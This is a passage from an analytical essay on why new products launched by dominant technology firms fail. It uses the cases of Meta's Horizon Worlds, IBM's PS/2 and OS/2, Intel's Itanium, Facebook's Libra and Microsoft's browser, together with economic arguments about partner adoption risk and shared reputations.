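These forecasts used wide definitions. Citi, for example, included virtual worlds that people reach through phones, computers and games consoles, so online games would count towards its total. The two estimates for 2030 are not yet due, but Gartner's is. Its figure of a quarter of the world's population is about two billion people, far more than play even the most popular online games every day.

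The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, citing internal documents, that Meta had wanted Horizon Worlds to have 500,000 monthly users by the end of that year. Meta had since cut the target to 280,000, and Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 users. Most visitors did not come back after their first month.

Spending kept growing anyway. Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets, smart glasses and the metaverse, had operating losses of 10.2 billion dollars in 2021, 13.7 billion in 2022, 16.1 billion in 2023, 17.7 billion in 2024 and 19.2 billion in 2025, according to Meta's annual reports. Its yearly revenue stayed near 2 billion. The division lost another 4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, bringing the total to almost 88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). That is about twelve times what Microsoft agreed to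 pay for Nokia's phone business and patent licence. The total includes smart glasses and long-term research as well as Horizon Worlds.

Peters (2026) reported in February that Meta had laid off about 10 percent of Reality Labs, closed three VR studios, discontinued its metaverse for work and was making Horizon Worlds "almost exclusively mobile". In March Meta said it would remove the app from its headsets in June, but it reversed part of the decision within days. Sutrich (2026) reported in *Horizon Worlds is officially dead on VR* that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had said existing worlds would remain playable in VR. Under Meta's notice to developers, nobody has been able to build or update a VR world since 15 June 2026.

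### When demand is missing

Unlike Google when it launched Google+, Meta owned the world's largest social network. It also made the headset and ran its app store, and no established rival stood between Horizon Worlds and headset owners. They could try it easily, and many did, but most did not return.

The example needs different numbers for this case. Suppose that buying and wearing a headset costs 40 units, the virtual setting is worth 5, and each contact adds only half a unit, because the user can already reach that person by phone. A user with 50 contacts, all of them in the virtual world, gets

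gain = 5 + (0.5 × 50) − 40 = −10

and is better off staying away. On the second social network, the same user gained 35 units if everybody moved together. There, people were stuck because each was waiting for the others. Here, they would leave even if everyone came.

The remedies differ as well. If people are waiting for each other to join, a firm can try to move a whole group at once, such as a school or a workplace, and the group will then stay on its own. If they don't want the product, a subsidy works only while it lasts, and the firm has to change the product or make it much easier to use. The forecasting mistakes differ too. Anyone who expected Google+ to succeed was right that people wanted social networks but wrong about which one they would choose. Metaverse forecasters overestimated the market itself, at least on the timetable they gave, so it made little difference which firm they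 backed.

Rivals did, to some extent, hold the users, since the games Roblox and Fortnite already offered popular virtual worlds. UC Today's *Meta's VR Metaverse Abandons Its Own VR* argues that these games built their audiences by being easy to reach, and that social platforms depend more on participation than on new technology. The games' popularity shows that many people enjoy virtual worlds, but their players use phones, consoles and computers. That choice is evidence against the headset, the part of the plan that Meta had staked its name on.

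The objection is stronger against the mobile version of Horizon Worlds. On phones, Meta is entering a market with established competitors, as Google did with Google+ in 2011, though Meta can draw on its users' contacts from Facebook and Instagram.

Meta's best defence is that it was early. Headsets are heavy and isolate their wearers, and a lighter one might change people's minds. In September 2026, Meta introduced VR glasses that weigh 100 grams and that it describes as comfortable for hours (Meta, 2026). Some of the work on Horizon Worlds also survives in the phone app, which keeps many of the same worlds. But being early can excuse any forecast that has no date, and Meta's target was for 2022. Meta is also promoting the new glasses for watching films and courtside sport and for working, none of which requires having friends in the metaverse.

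## Firms and governments that withheld consent: PS/2, Itanium and Libra

Many launches need the agreement of other firms or governments, whereas Meta needed nobody's permission to put Horizon Worlds on its own headsets. A new hardware standard depends on other manufacturers building to it, a new processor depends on software companies adapting their programs, and a new currency depends on regulators allowing it. If any of these parties refuses, customers may never get to decide whether they want the product.

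### How the chances multiply

Adner (2012), in *The Wide Lens*, distinguishes two such risks. Co-innovation risk is the risk that other inventions the product needs will arrive late or not at all. Philips, for example, made excellent high-definition televisions in the mid-1980s, before the necessary cameras and broadcasting standards existed, and wrote off $2.5 billion. Adoption chain risk is the risk that partners will not adopt the product, which they must do before customers can judge it.

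In 2006, in *Match Your Innovation Strategy to Your Innovation Ecosystem*, Adner had advised firms to estimate the chance that each partner would deliver on time. A firm that needs all its partners has to multiply these chances. Suppose a launch needs three partners, each with an 80 percent chance of delivering, and each decides independently. The chance that all three deliver is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

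or about 51 percent. Each partner looks like a safe bet, but the launch is close to a coin toss. With five such partners the chance falls to 33 percent. To bring a launch with three partners back to 80 percent, each of them would have to be about 93 percent certain.

The chance of success falls this fast only if the firm needs every partner. If any one of the three would do, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. A phone can do without any particular small app, but a payment service needs a licence where the law requires one. The calculation also assumes that the partners decide independently. If they always decide alike, the chance of getting all three is 80 percent, and if their refusals never coincide, it is only 40 percent. Partners who watch each other are closer to deciding alike, which improves the odds but also means that when one leaves, others are likely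 to follow.

Michelin, then the world's largest tyre maker, faced adoption chain risk when it launched its PAX tyre in 1998. A driver could go another 125 miles on the tyre after a puncture. Michelin persuaded Goodyear, its largest rival, to support the design, and several carmakers fitted it. In 2004 the research firm J.D. Power forecast that more than 80 percent of cars would have tyres of this general type by 2010. But repairing a PAX tyre took new equipment and specially trained staff, and few garages would pay for them while so few cars had the tyres. Drivers with a puncture often had to buy new tyres at about 300 dollars each, and Michelin stopped developing the system in 2007.

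Adner calls the problem fully predictable, but it is easier to see afterwards, and no firm can measure the 80 percent in the example in advance. The arithmetic is more useful as a warning to forecasters who judge a launch by its most enthusiastic partner.

### IBM's PS/2 and the Micro Channel

IBM built its first personal computer, in 1981, largely from parts that other companies sold. *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) argues that this got IBM into the market quickly but also let other firms make compatible machines, known as clones. IBM's share of the American PC market fell from 41 percent in 1985 to 30 percent in 1986. In April 1987 IBM responded with a new line, the Personal System/2 (PS/2).

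The more expensive models had a new bus, the Micro Channel. A bus is the pathway through which the parts of a computer, including plug-in cards, exchange data. The Micro Channel could move 32 bits at a time, compared with 16 in IBM's older AT model. It also let several processors share the pathway and configured new cards automatically. IBM hoped that an entirely new design would also keep other companies from cloning its machines, according to IBM's *The PS/2*.

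Companies needed a license to IBM's patents to build Micro Channel computers legally. IBM had raised its maximum royalty from 1 percent of sales to 5 percent, Tech Monitor reported. In May 1988 it added that clone makers would first have to pay between 1 and 5 percent of their past sales of older models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Will Pursue Back Fees for ‘Clones’ of PCs* (1988). Clone makers had sold about 33 billion dollars' worth of computers by the end of 1987, so back fees on all of those sales would have totaled between 330 million and 1.65 billion dollars. The actual total would have been smaller because Compaq and Tandy, two of the largest clone makers, already had patent-sharing agreements with IBM. But many of the small Asian manufacturers had very thin margins.

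In return they would have got a computer that was harder to sell. Customers' existing expansion cards did not fit it. Lewis (1988), in *Introducing the First PS2 Clones*, put the price of a Micro Channel machine about 30 percent above that of Tandy's and Dell's existing models, and some machines with the old bus were faster than IBM's new ones. The Micro Channel's advantages would appear when people ran several programs at once or added processors, which few did in 1988.

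In September 1988 nine manufacturers, led by Compaq, announced a rival bus called EISA, which offered similar performance and still took the old cards. More than 50 other companies endorsed it, including Intel and Microsoft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Irvine’s AST Among 60 Firms Planning to Develop New System* (1988). In Bresnahan's account, those two sided against IBM because they sold processors and software to every PC maker, so cheap clones enlarged their market and a standard under IBM's control would have shrunk it. On the day of the EISA announcement, IBM introduced a PS/2 model that also took the old cards.

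The research firm Dataquest still thought the Micro Channel would win the expensive end of the market. Dataquest's *PC Logic Chip Sets* (June 1989) forecast that the Micro Channel's share of chip sets, the chips that connect a processor to the rest of a PC, would rise from 2 percent to 17 percent by 1993, while EISA would reach only about 3 percent because it was late. The forecast seems to have left out IBM's own machines, since Dataquest counted 61,000 Micro Channel chip sets for 1988, and IBM had sold about a million Micro Channel PCs by September of that year. If so, it was a forecast of how many other manufacturers would adopt IBM's standard. Dataquest expected their orders to grow almost eightfold in 1990.

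Zachmann (1990) wrote in PC Magazine that only a handful of vendors had introduced Micro Channel clones and that their sales were "thoroughly underwhelming". IBM sold about 3 million PS/2s in the first two years, and a spokeswoman called the line the fastest-selling computer in the company's history. Customers bought the computers, but few other manufacturers adopted the Micro Channel standard, which was supposed to restore IBM's control. IBM stopped adding models to the line in 1992.

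EISA did not displace the old bus in ordinary PCs either, but PCI, a later Intel design, did. PCI's expansion cards drew heavily on Micro Channel technology, according to the *PCI/Micro Channel White Paper*, and more than 300 companies joined the group behind PCI within three years. Manufacturers were evidently willing to replace the old bus, and even to use IBM's ideas, once the terms suited them.

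In 1995 IBM shipped 4.8 million of the 59.7 million PCs sold worldwide, or 8 percent, according to *Worldwide PC Market Grew 24 Percent in 1995*. This worldwide share is not strictly comparable with the earlier American figures, and the Micro Channel was only one cause of IBM's decline. IBM also had internal conflicts over the PC, and Compaq had beaten it to market with a computer based on Intel's 80386 processor before the PS/2 existed.

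### OS/2

IBM and Microsoft introduced a new operating system, OS/2, together with the PS/2. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, predicted that it would dominate its field by late 1989. By September 1988 Microsoft had moved the date to 1991, according to *The Waiting Game That Microsoft Can't Lose* in Business Week (Brandt, 1988). Dataquest estimated that only 10.6 percent of the 6.6 million suitable PCs sold that year, about 700,000, would use OS/2. It cost more than twice as much as MS-DOS, Microsoft's existing system, and needed four megabytes of memory when most PCs had one. The extra memory cost about $2,000.

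Brandt's title refers to Microsoft's position. If customers rejected OS/2, they would go on buying MS-DOS, so Microsoft would be paid either way. IBM's plan depended on a partner that did not need it to succeed. In 1990 Microsoft released Windows 3.0, which put a graphical interface on top of MS-DOS and ran people's existing programs. It sold millions of copies, and Microsoft chose to back Windows over OS/2. Markoff (1992), in *I.B.M. and Microsoft Settle Operating-System Feud*, reported that programmers and buyers had been afraid to commit to either company's new systems.

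IBM tried again alone in late 1994 with OS/2 Warp. Its long-term goal was about 25 percent of the market, up from well under 10 percent, according to *IBM Predicts Warp, Its New OS/2 Line, Will Top Mac Sales*. In 1999, the federal judge in the antitrust case against Microsoft found that OS/2 had peaked at 10 percent of the market for PCs with Intel-compatible processors and about 2,500 applications, while Windows had more than 70,000 (*The Applications Barrier to Entry*, posted by the Justice Department in 2006).

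The same loop later left Windows Phone short of apps, but in the case of OS/2 Microsoft benefited from it. The judge also explained how a small system can grow for a while and then stall. The first company to sell a spreadsheet for OS/2 has no competitors there, which may be reason enough to write one. Once every important category has its first program, that incentive is gone, and there are still too few users to attract a second program in each.

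IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to win developers and copying the interfaces that Windows programs use, so that those programs would run on OS/2. Microsoft kept adding interfaces faster than IBM could copy them. In 1995 IBM calculated that its own PC business would lose 70 to 90 percent of its sales volume if it did not install Windows 95. So IBM could not fully support OS/2 even in the part of the market it controlled, and in 1996 it stopped trying to persuade developers.

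### Itanium

In the 1990s, most of the world's PCs and a growing share of its servers ran on Intel processors that used the x86 instruction set. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, and a program prepared for one will not run on another without translation. The x86 processors then used 32-bit addresses, which can distinguish 2³² bytes of memory, or about 4 gigabytes, and large databases needed more. Intel could have lengthened the addresses and kept the rest of x86, but from 1994 it worked with Hewlett-Packard on an entirely new 64-bit instruction set. It began selling Itanium, the first processor to use the new set, in 2001, about two years late.

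An ordinary processor of the period examined instructions as they arrived and determined which ones it could carry out at the same time. Itanium left that task to the compiler, the software that turns a programmer's text into instructions. The compiler packed instructions into bundles of three, with a short code marking which ones could run together. This simplified part of the chip and worked well for regular calculations on long lists of numbers. But a compiler cannot determine in advance how long each piece of data will take to arrive from memory, or which way a program will branch. The computer scientist Donald Knuth said in 2008 that "the wished-for compilers were basically impossible to write".

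The problem was worse for old programs, because their x86 instructions contained none of this information. Early Itaniums translated those instructions in hardware and ran the programs much more slowly than Intel's cheaper x86 processors did. Customers therefore gained nothing until software companies had prepared and tested new versions, and those companies had little reason to hurry while few customers owned the machines.

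In April 2003 AMD, a smaller rival of Intel with a licence to make x86 processors, began selling the Opteron. It widened the x86 registers, which hold the numbers a processor is working on, from 32 to 64 bits and doubled the number of general-purpose registers from 8 to 16. It kept the old instructions, so existing 32-bit programs ran at full speed. AMD had removed most of the links in Adner's chain, because a customer could buy an Opteron for the software it already used and move to 64 bits later, program by program, or never.

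AMD's 64-bit chips still needed an operating system, and Microsoft had agreed in 2002 to write a version of Windows for them. In February 2004 Intel announced that it would add 64-bit extensions to its own x86 processors, compatible with AMD's. Microsoft had reportedly refused to support a second, incompatible set of extensions. With Windows available on both companies' 64-bit x86 chips from 2005, most customers had no reason left to switch to Itanium's instruction set.

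IDC forecast in 1997 that sales of Itanium servers would reach $38 billion in 2001. It later counted 184,000 Itanium systems sold from 2001 to 2007. Even at $200,000 each, far more than the typical price, those systems would have brought in $36.8 billion over seven years, less than the forecast for 2001 alone. Gartner counted 55,000 Itanium servers and 8.4 million x86 servers in 2007.

Itanium was late and compilers for it were hard to write, which would have hurt it even without competition from AMD. The second generation, in 2002, was much faster than the first and sold to some owners of large, specialised systems. But the best evidence that compatibility mattered more than lateness or compilers is that Intel added 64-bit support to its own x86 chips, in direct competition with Itanium. It would hardly have done so if customers had been willing to move.

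The launch did damage some of Intel's competitors. Compaq, which owned the respected Alpha processor, decided in 2001 to phase it out in favour of Itanium, and Hewlett-Packard gave up its own design too. Those decisions left Hewlett-Packard dependent on Intel. It agreed to pay Intel about 690 million dollars to keep Itanium in production until 2017, according to documents in its lawsuit against the software company Oracle, which had stopped developing for the chip. Intel shipped the last Itaniums in 2021. It had remained the leading maker of server processors for most of that time, and those processors used the instruction set it had tried to replace, with its rival's extension.

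### Libra

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency for global payments. A reserve of bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies would back every coin, so that its value would not swing as Bitcoin's does. An association in Geneva would manage the reserve, and its members would each invest at least 10 million dollars and run the transaction ledger on their own computers. Facebook planned to put a wallet for the coins in Messenger and WhatsApp, but the company would have only one vote among many in the association. Twenty-eight organisations signed up initially, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Uber and Spotify, and the association hoped to have 100 by its launch in the first half of 2020. A few months before the announcement, Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, had estimated that a Facebook currency could bring the company as much as 19 billion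 dollars in extra revenue by 2021.

Facebook had avoided IBM's mistake with the clone makers by offering its partners a share of control, where IBM had asked for royalties. But it also needed governments' consent, and they objected within days. Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in July that Libra raised serious concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. In September the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that France could not authorise Libra on European soil because it threatened the monetary sovereignty of states.

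These worries were serious because about 2.7 billion people used at least one of Facebook's apps each month. If many of them moved their savings into Libra, a country with a weak currency could lose control of its money supply, and a rush to cash in the coins could force the association to sell government debt quickly. A start-up with the same design would not have posed either problem for years.

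PayPal left Libra on 4 October 2019. Four days later two US senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that members could expect close scrutiny "not only on Libra-related payment activities, but on all payment activities". All three left on 11 October, along with eBay and Mercado Pago, and Booking Holdings followed before the remaining 21 members signed the charter on 14 October. Five of the six payment companies had left within ten days. Their chances of staying were far from independent, because the same threat applied to all of them and each had an existing business worth much more than its place in Libra.

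The association then tried to meet the objections. In April 2020 it proposed coins tied to single currencies, such as the dollar, and a smaller role for the multi-currency coin. It renamed the project Diem in December. In May 2021 it withdrew its application for a Swiss licence and planned a dollar coin that Silvergate, a bank in California, would issue. In January 2022 it sold its technology and other assets to Silvergate for about 182 million dollars in cash and shares, without having issued a coin. Stuart Levey, its chief executive, said that talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead.

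No American regulator published a formal refusal of Libra. David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, wrote in 2024 that it was stopped for political reasons and that the legal and regulatory questions had answers. He is not a neutral witness, but later events partly support his account. Other companies' dollar-backed coins grew from a few billion dollars in 2019 to more than $250 billion by the summer of 2025, when Congress passed a law to license their issuers. Regulators did have real reasons to treat a currency with Facebook's reach differently from a small one. Libra ended before any customer could try it, so its failure does not show whether people would have used it.

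### What each firm controlled

| Launch | What the firm controlled | Whose consent it needed | What they could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS/2 | The Micro Channel patents and about 30 percent of US PC sales | Makers of clones and expansion cards | Extend the old bus |
| OS/2 | The system itself, after 1992, and IBM's own PCs | Microsoft and software developers | Sell or write for Windows |
| Itanium | The design, the factories and most x86 production | Software companies and server makers | Stay with x86 |
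| Libra | The software and apps with 2.7 billion users | Regulators and payment companies | Keep existing payment systems |

IBM's PS/2 and Intel's Itanium both lost to extensions of the companies' own earlier designs. The old PC bus and the x86 instruction set had become so common that other companies could build on them, and customers preferred an extension to a replacement. A dominant firm's past success can therefore give its partners the alternative they need to refuse its new product. Facebook had no such earlier product in payments, but regulators could refuse Libra without an alternative because they would lose nothing if it never launched and would be blamed if it launched and went wrong.

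Better terms would probably have helped IBM, since manufacturers later adopted PCI, a similar technology. They would have helped Intel less, because customers were put off by the work of replacing their software, which a cheaper chip would not have removed. Facebook had already offered its partners generous terms, but the objections came from governments, which had no use for those terms.

All of these firms had impressive support at first. Microsoft backed OS/2, and Visa and Mastercard joined Libra. Compaq gave up its Alpha processor for Itanium, and Hewlett-Packard gave up its own processor too. But a partner's support commits it to little until it gives something up. Compaq and Hewlett-Packard could not easily go back, whereas Libra's first members had signed only non-binding letters, and seven of them left within four months.

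## The old business that holds back the new one

Clone makers rejected IBM's PS/2, but by then the company's PC unit had already lost its freedom to the rest of IBM. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) uses the cases of IBM's PC and Microsoft's web browser to explain why dominant firms do badly in new markets. Both products succeeded at first. IBM's first PC sold far beyond its forecast, and Microsoft's browser overtook the market leader, but both companies then gave up much of what they had won.

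### Assets that two businesses have to share

A dominant firm should have an edge over a start-up in a new market, because it can use its brand and sales force where they help and set up a separate unit that behaves like a start-up where they don't. Bresnahan and colleagues agree that this works for assets such as factories, because the firm can build a second one. But a firm has only one reputation, so customers who know that it owns both units will judge each by what the other does. Credit ratings work similarly. Losses at one small unit of the insurer AIG cut off credit for all the others.

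Economists say there are diseconomies of scope when one firm running two businesses bears higher costs than two separate firms would:

c(old + new) > c(old) + c(new)

An invented example shows how a shared reputation can have this effect on profits. Suppose a firm's reputation, r, ranges from 0 (fast and cheap) to 10 (slow and reliable). The old business sells to banks and earns 100 − (10 − r)². The new one sells to hobbyists and earns 30 − r². As separate companies, they would choose r = 10 and r = 0 and earn 130 in total. A single company running both does best with r = 5, where the old business earns 75 and the new one 5. That total of 80 is less than the 100 it would earn by closing the new business. If the new market were worth 90 instead of 30, the company would keep both businesses and earn 140, but two separate firms would earn 190.

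The managers of the two units will also fight over r. Bonuses cannot settle the fight, because senior management cannot measure effort and results well enough to write contracts that reward both managers for the value of the whole firm. Selling the new unit would end the conflict. Otherwise someone has to control the shared asset, and in both historical cases the old business got control of the new one. The conflict tends to start late, since a small unit has little effect on its parent's reputation until it succeeds.

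### Two older explanations

One standard explanation is cannibalisation. Suppose a new product would earn 30, but 20 of that would come from customers who now buy the firm's old product. The firm gains only 10, while a start-up would gain the full 30, so the start-up will invest more. If this is right, a dominant firm should hold back only where the new product takes sales from the old one. The prediction weakens if a rival is about to take those sales anyway, because holding back would not save them.

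The other explanation is that firms cannot change their routines. *IBM and Its Imitators* recounts how Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared firms to skilled practitioners with ingrained habits. On this view, a dominant firm notices the new market late, treats it as an extension of the old one, and brings the wrong skills to it, even when it has every incentive to succeed. Henderson had helped develop this line of research.

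In an earlier draft, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson stated flatly that the two companies' difficulties came from neither cause. In the published chapter they are more careful, and object mainly to treating every decline as proof of bad management. Unlike both older explanations, theirs predicts that a new unit with enough money and the right skills will still lose its independence, possibly before it has taken any sales from the old business.

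### IBM's PC unit

In the 1970s, IBM mainly sold mainframes (big central computers) to large organisations, through a sales force that knew those customers well. It ignored personal computers because their buyers were hobbyists, until office workers began buying Apple machines to run spreadsheets. A group under Bill Lowe in Boca Raton, Florida, then proposed that IBM make its own personal computer.

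Under IBM's normal procedure, every division could have its say, and developing the PC might have taken two or three years. The same procedure had just produced the 4300, IBM's response to cheaper minicomputers. Its design and price were a compromise between divisions, and customers largely rejected it. So Frank Cary, the chief executive, gave the PC group less than a year and had it report directly to him. Other senior managers could object to its plans only if they immediately travelled to headquarters to defend the objection, and for a year none did.

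The group bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, gave outside companies the details they needed to make software and add-ons, and sold the machine through Sears and ComputerLand. IBM's name attracted corporate buyers. The group deliberately kept its official forecast no higher than the number of IBM installations worldwide, just over 200,000, but the first models eventually sold several million. By 1984 the PC unit had more than 4 billion dollars in revenue and would have been the third-largest computer company in the world on its own.

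As IBM's PC unit grew, it came into conflict with the rest of the company. In 1983 it launched the PCjr, a home computer with a keyboard that people inside and outside IBM ridiculed. A small firm would have been happy with its sales, but IBM had to write off unsold machines, and the press covered the failure. The mainframe divisions complained that such public mistakes damaged the reputation for reliability on which they depended. Salespeople resented earning no commission when Sears sold a PC to one of their customers.

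In 1983 IBM stopped letting its PC unit report directly to the chief executive. In January 1985 it gave another division control of sales to dealers, and soon afterwards it moved Don Estridge, the unit's head, to a different job. In June it moved 200 of the unit's top executives from Florida to a site near headquarters. New PCs now had to satisfy the other divisions, and they were reliable, expensive and late. Mainframe managers valued the PS/2's new bus because it would help PCs reach data on large systems, which few PC buyers wanted to do yet.

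The order of events is good evidence against cannibalisation. IBM absorbed the unit in 1985, when PCs were taking no significant sales from mainframes. Mainframes faced serious competition only years later, and more from minicomputers and workstations than from PCs. The unit's early record is also evidence against the idea that IBM could not change its habits. But Bresnahan and colleagues allow that, after 1985, managers may have been applying mainframe thinking to PCs, as the economist Richard Langlois has suggested. The two explanations can work together, because the conflict would explain why mainframe managers gained control, and their habits would explain some of what they did with the unit.

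The evidence on IBM's reasons for absorbing its PC unit is thin, because the committee that made the company's main decisions left few papers. Bresnahan and colleagues rely on journalists' accounts, Lowe's memoir and the notes for his original proposal. They admit that nobody knows whether IBM's leaders calculated that absorbing the unit would be profitable or the unit lost a political fight. They still conclude that the reorganisation made IBM's loss of technical leadership inevitable, which these sources cannot show. Clone makers could buy the same Intel processors and Microsoft software whoever ran IBM's PC unit. An independent unit would probably have brought out better machines sooner, but it might still have lost control of the design.

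IBM's retreat ended its own lead in PCs, but a single firm, Microsoft, later gained control of the PC standard with Windows.

### Microsoft's browser

A decade after IBM absorbed its PC unit, Microsoft was the dominant firm and faced a newcomer. In April 1994, employees proposed to its senior managers that it make a web browser. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, the managers decided only to build internet connections into Windows and to leave browsers to other companies. But Bill Gates said in 1998 that he had decided that same month to integrate the technology into Windows. The Register's *How Bill Gates discovered the Web* (1998) compared his account with documents from May 1995, one of which described Microsoft's browser development as chaotic. An early date helped Microsoft defend itself in court against the government's accusation that it was using Windows to crush Netscape, the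 start-up whose browser led the market.

Brad Silverberg, a senior manager at Microsoft, organised a small group to work on the web without approval. In April 1995 the group spent an evening browsing the web with Gates. On 26 May Gates told the company that the internet was the "most important single development" since the IBM PC, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 26th*.

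Like IBM, Microsoft then set up a separate division, which grew to about 4,500 people. It spent more than 100 million dollars a year developing its browser, Internet Explorer, and 30 million marketing it, according to ITPro Today's *Findings of fact in the Microsoft antitrust case*. It then gave the browser away. In an April 1996 memo that the Department of Justice later used in court, Microsoft executive Brad Chase called the browser a "no revenue product" but warned that without enough users Microsoft would lose the battle over internet standards. Internet Explorer's share of browser use rose from around 5 percent in January 1996 to 36 percent in November 1997, while Netscape's fell from above 80 percent to 55 percent, according to the court findings that HackerNoon reprinted.

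Winning those users hurt Microsoft's older businesses. The browser division wanted to reach everyone at once, including people using Macs or old versions of Windows. The Windows division wanted the best new software to run only on Windows 95, to give people a reason to upgrade. The Windows division also had to force PC makers to ship Internet Explorer when their customers preferred Netscape. AOL, the largest internet provider, turned down money for distributing the browser and demanded a place on the Windows desktop, which Microsoft had reserved for its own online service, MSN. Microsoft gave in, and many MSN employees quit over the next year.

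The deepest conflict was over developers. If programs could run inside a browser, they could run on any computer, and customers would have less reason to buy Windows. Gates and his closest advisers mostly sided with the browser division while Netscape was a threat. Once victory looked likely, they dissolved the division and gave the browser to the Windows group, not long after the release of Internet Explorer 3 in August 1996. The group's head, Jim Allchin, urged Microsoft to bundle the browser with Windows in an e-mail that FindLaw quotes. Silverberg eventually left the company, as did many others who had wanted to build internet businesses.

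Bresnahan and colleagues are reluctant to call this a mistake, since it protected Windows and Office, which they describe as "the two largest profit streams ever created". But it left Microsoft with little part in search or social networks. Microsoft eventually lost even its lead in browsers, when Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer. Farquhar notes that Google also gave its browser away.

The internal e-mails and memos from the antitrust case make this episode much better documented than IBM's, but it is a weaker test of the theory. Microsoft's managers saw from the spring of 1995 that a browser could make Windows less valuable. A firm that only wanted to protect its old profits would also have invested heavily while Netscape threatened them and stopped once Netscape was beaten, so cannibalisation can explain both the effort and the retreat. The disputes over AOL and the desktop show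 that sharing caused problems of its own, but not that those problems decided the outcome.

Two cases also cannot show how common the problem is. Bresnahan and colleagues note that IBM moved successfully into electronic computing and later into services, and Microsoft into applications and games. They suggest, as a preliminary finding, that these moves caused little conflict over shared assets. To test this explanation, someone would have to measure the conflict before knowing how the venture turned out. Otherwise, one could explain any success by assuming that the conflict was small.

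### Dosi's objection

The economist Giovanni Dosi's *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"* (2012) praises the paper's histories but disputes the theory it draws from them. Dosi treats IBM's capabilities, its shared picture of what kind of company it was, and its internal politics as the basic facts, which change slowly even when the people at the top change. He accepts that diseconomies of scope are real but argues that they result from the mismatch between those capabilities and the new market, so an explanation based only on scope leaves out much of the story.

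He objected more strongly to the suggestion that the retreats were rational. It reminded him of Dr. Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who finds a good reason for every disaster. If whatever a firm did was its best choice given its incentives, no outcome could count as a mistake.

Bresnahan and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Their chapter already answers part of the objection, since it claims only that nobody can show the decisions were irrational at the time. The rest depends on whether IBM had a better option. Dosi thought it probably did. He suggested a kind of "IBM Holding" that would own the mainframe and PC businesses without managing them together, though he also thought this would have gone against how the organisation understood itself. If Bresnahan and colleagues are right, it might not have worked anyway, because customers would still have seen IBM's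 name on both products. A spin-off under another name would have avoided that problem, but IBM did not try one.

### Thompson on Microsoft and Nokia

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse* that Microsoft and Nokia lost in smartphones partly because each assumed that its old dominance would carry over. Both then refused to build on rival phone systems for fear of losing control. Nokia could have adopted Android and competed on manufacturing and distribution, where it was strongest, but it chose Windows Phone. Microsoft could have brought Office to Apple's and Google's devices early, but Steve Ballmer held back Office for the iPad until a touch version for Windows was ready. Satya Nadella released the iPad version about a month after he replaced Ballmer.

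Microsoft's case fits the theory of shared assets well. Office earns most if it works well on every device, but Windows gains if Office works best on Windows. Stratechery (2014) had already described these as "conflicting incentives". Lack of skill cannot explain the delay in releasing Office for iPad, because Microsoft had done the work on that version under Ballmer.

Nadella settled the conflict the opposite way from Gates. In 2015 he put Windows in a separate division from the cloud and Office businesses, and in 2018 he broke that division up, as Stratechery's *The End of Windows* recounts. In the latest quarter before the break-up, Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 98 percent and the division that included Windows grew 2 percent, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Microsoft Reorganizes to Fuel Cloud and A.I. Businesses* (pbokelly, 2018). As in the invented example, running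 the firm for the old business makes less sense as the new one becomes more valuable.

Thompson puts more weight on culture. He thinks Microsoft's success had led employees to stop questioning the primacy of Windows, which is close to Dosi's position. The long delay supports this view. But he also doubts that investors would have accepted the change a decade earlier, when Windows was still the biggest part of the company. That seems to fit the explanation that Microsoft was protecting its profits better than the explanation that it was acting out of habit.

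Nokia fits the theory less well. Thompson argues that its success had never depended on its operating system or apps, so adopting Android would have threatened little of its income. He suspects Nokia turned Android down out of pride, which would be a mistake of judgement rather than a problem caused by running two businesses.

Thompson concludes from these cases that we should assume the winners of one era will be handicapped in the next. Google is an awkward exception, since it already dominated search when it captured most of the smartphone market with Android. One possible reason is that its two businesses did not conflict over the assets they shared, because search gained from every additional person a free phone system brought online. Thompson applies his rule to AI cautiously, observing that Apple and Amazon both expect AI models to become commodities, which would conveniently suit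 their existing businesses. He does not predict that either will fail, and he admits that in early 2023 he was worried about Google and not about them.

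## How often dominant firms fail, and who gains

Google carried its strength into a new market with Android. The failed launches described so far don't show how many other dominant firms have done the same.

### Why a list of failures has no failure rate

Suppose dominant firms made 20 flagship launches in some period and 8 of them failed, a failure rate of 40 percent. A list of famous failures would contain only those 8. It would look the same if the 8 failures had come from 10 launches, a rate of 80 percent, or from 1,000, a rate of 0.8 percent.

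Lists of causes have the same weakness. Suppose 6 of the 8 failed products entered their markets late. If 9 of the 12 successful products were also late, lateness made no difference, because three-quarters of each group was late. If only 3 of the 12 were late, then 6 of the 9 late launches failed, compared with 2 of the 11 early ones, and a forecaster should take lateness seriously. The explanations for Windows Phone and Google+ rest on evidence about each case, such as phone shipments and the time users spent, so they don't depend on such a count. But nobody can turn them into odds without knowing how often products succeeded under the same conditions.

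Recorded failure rates can also be too low because market researchers don't track products that fail very early. If 8 of 20 launches fail, but 4 of those fail before anyone measures their sales, the records will show 16 launches and 4 failures, a rate of 25 percent instead of 40 percent.

### What the studies counted

*The Future of Platforms* (Cusumano, Yoffie and Gawer, 2020) gives a widely quoted comparison of 43 successful platforms with 209 failed ones. The 43 come from the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies between 1995 and 2015. The 209 are direct competitors, found through those companies' annual reports, that had failed or had disappeared as independent companies.

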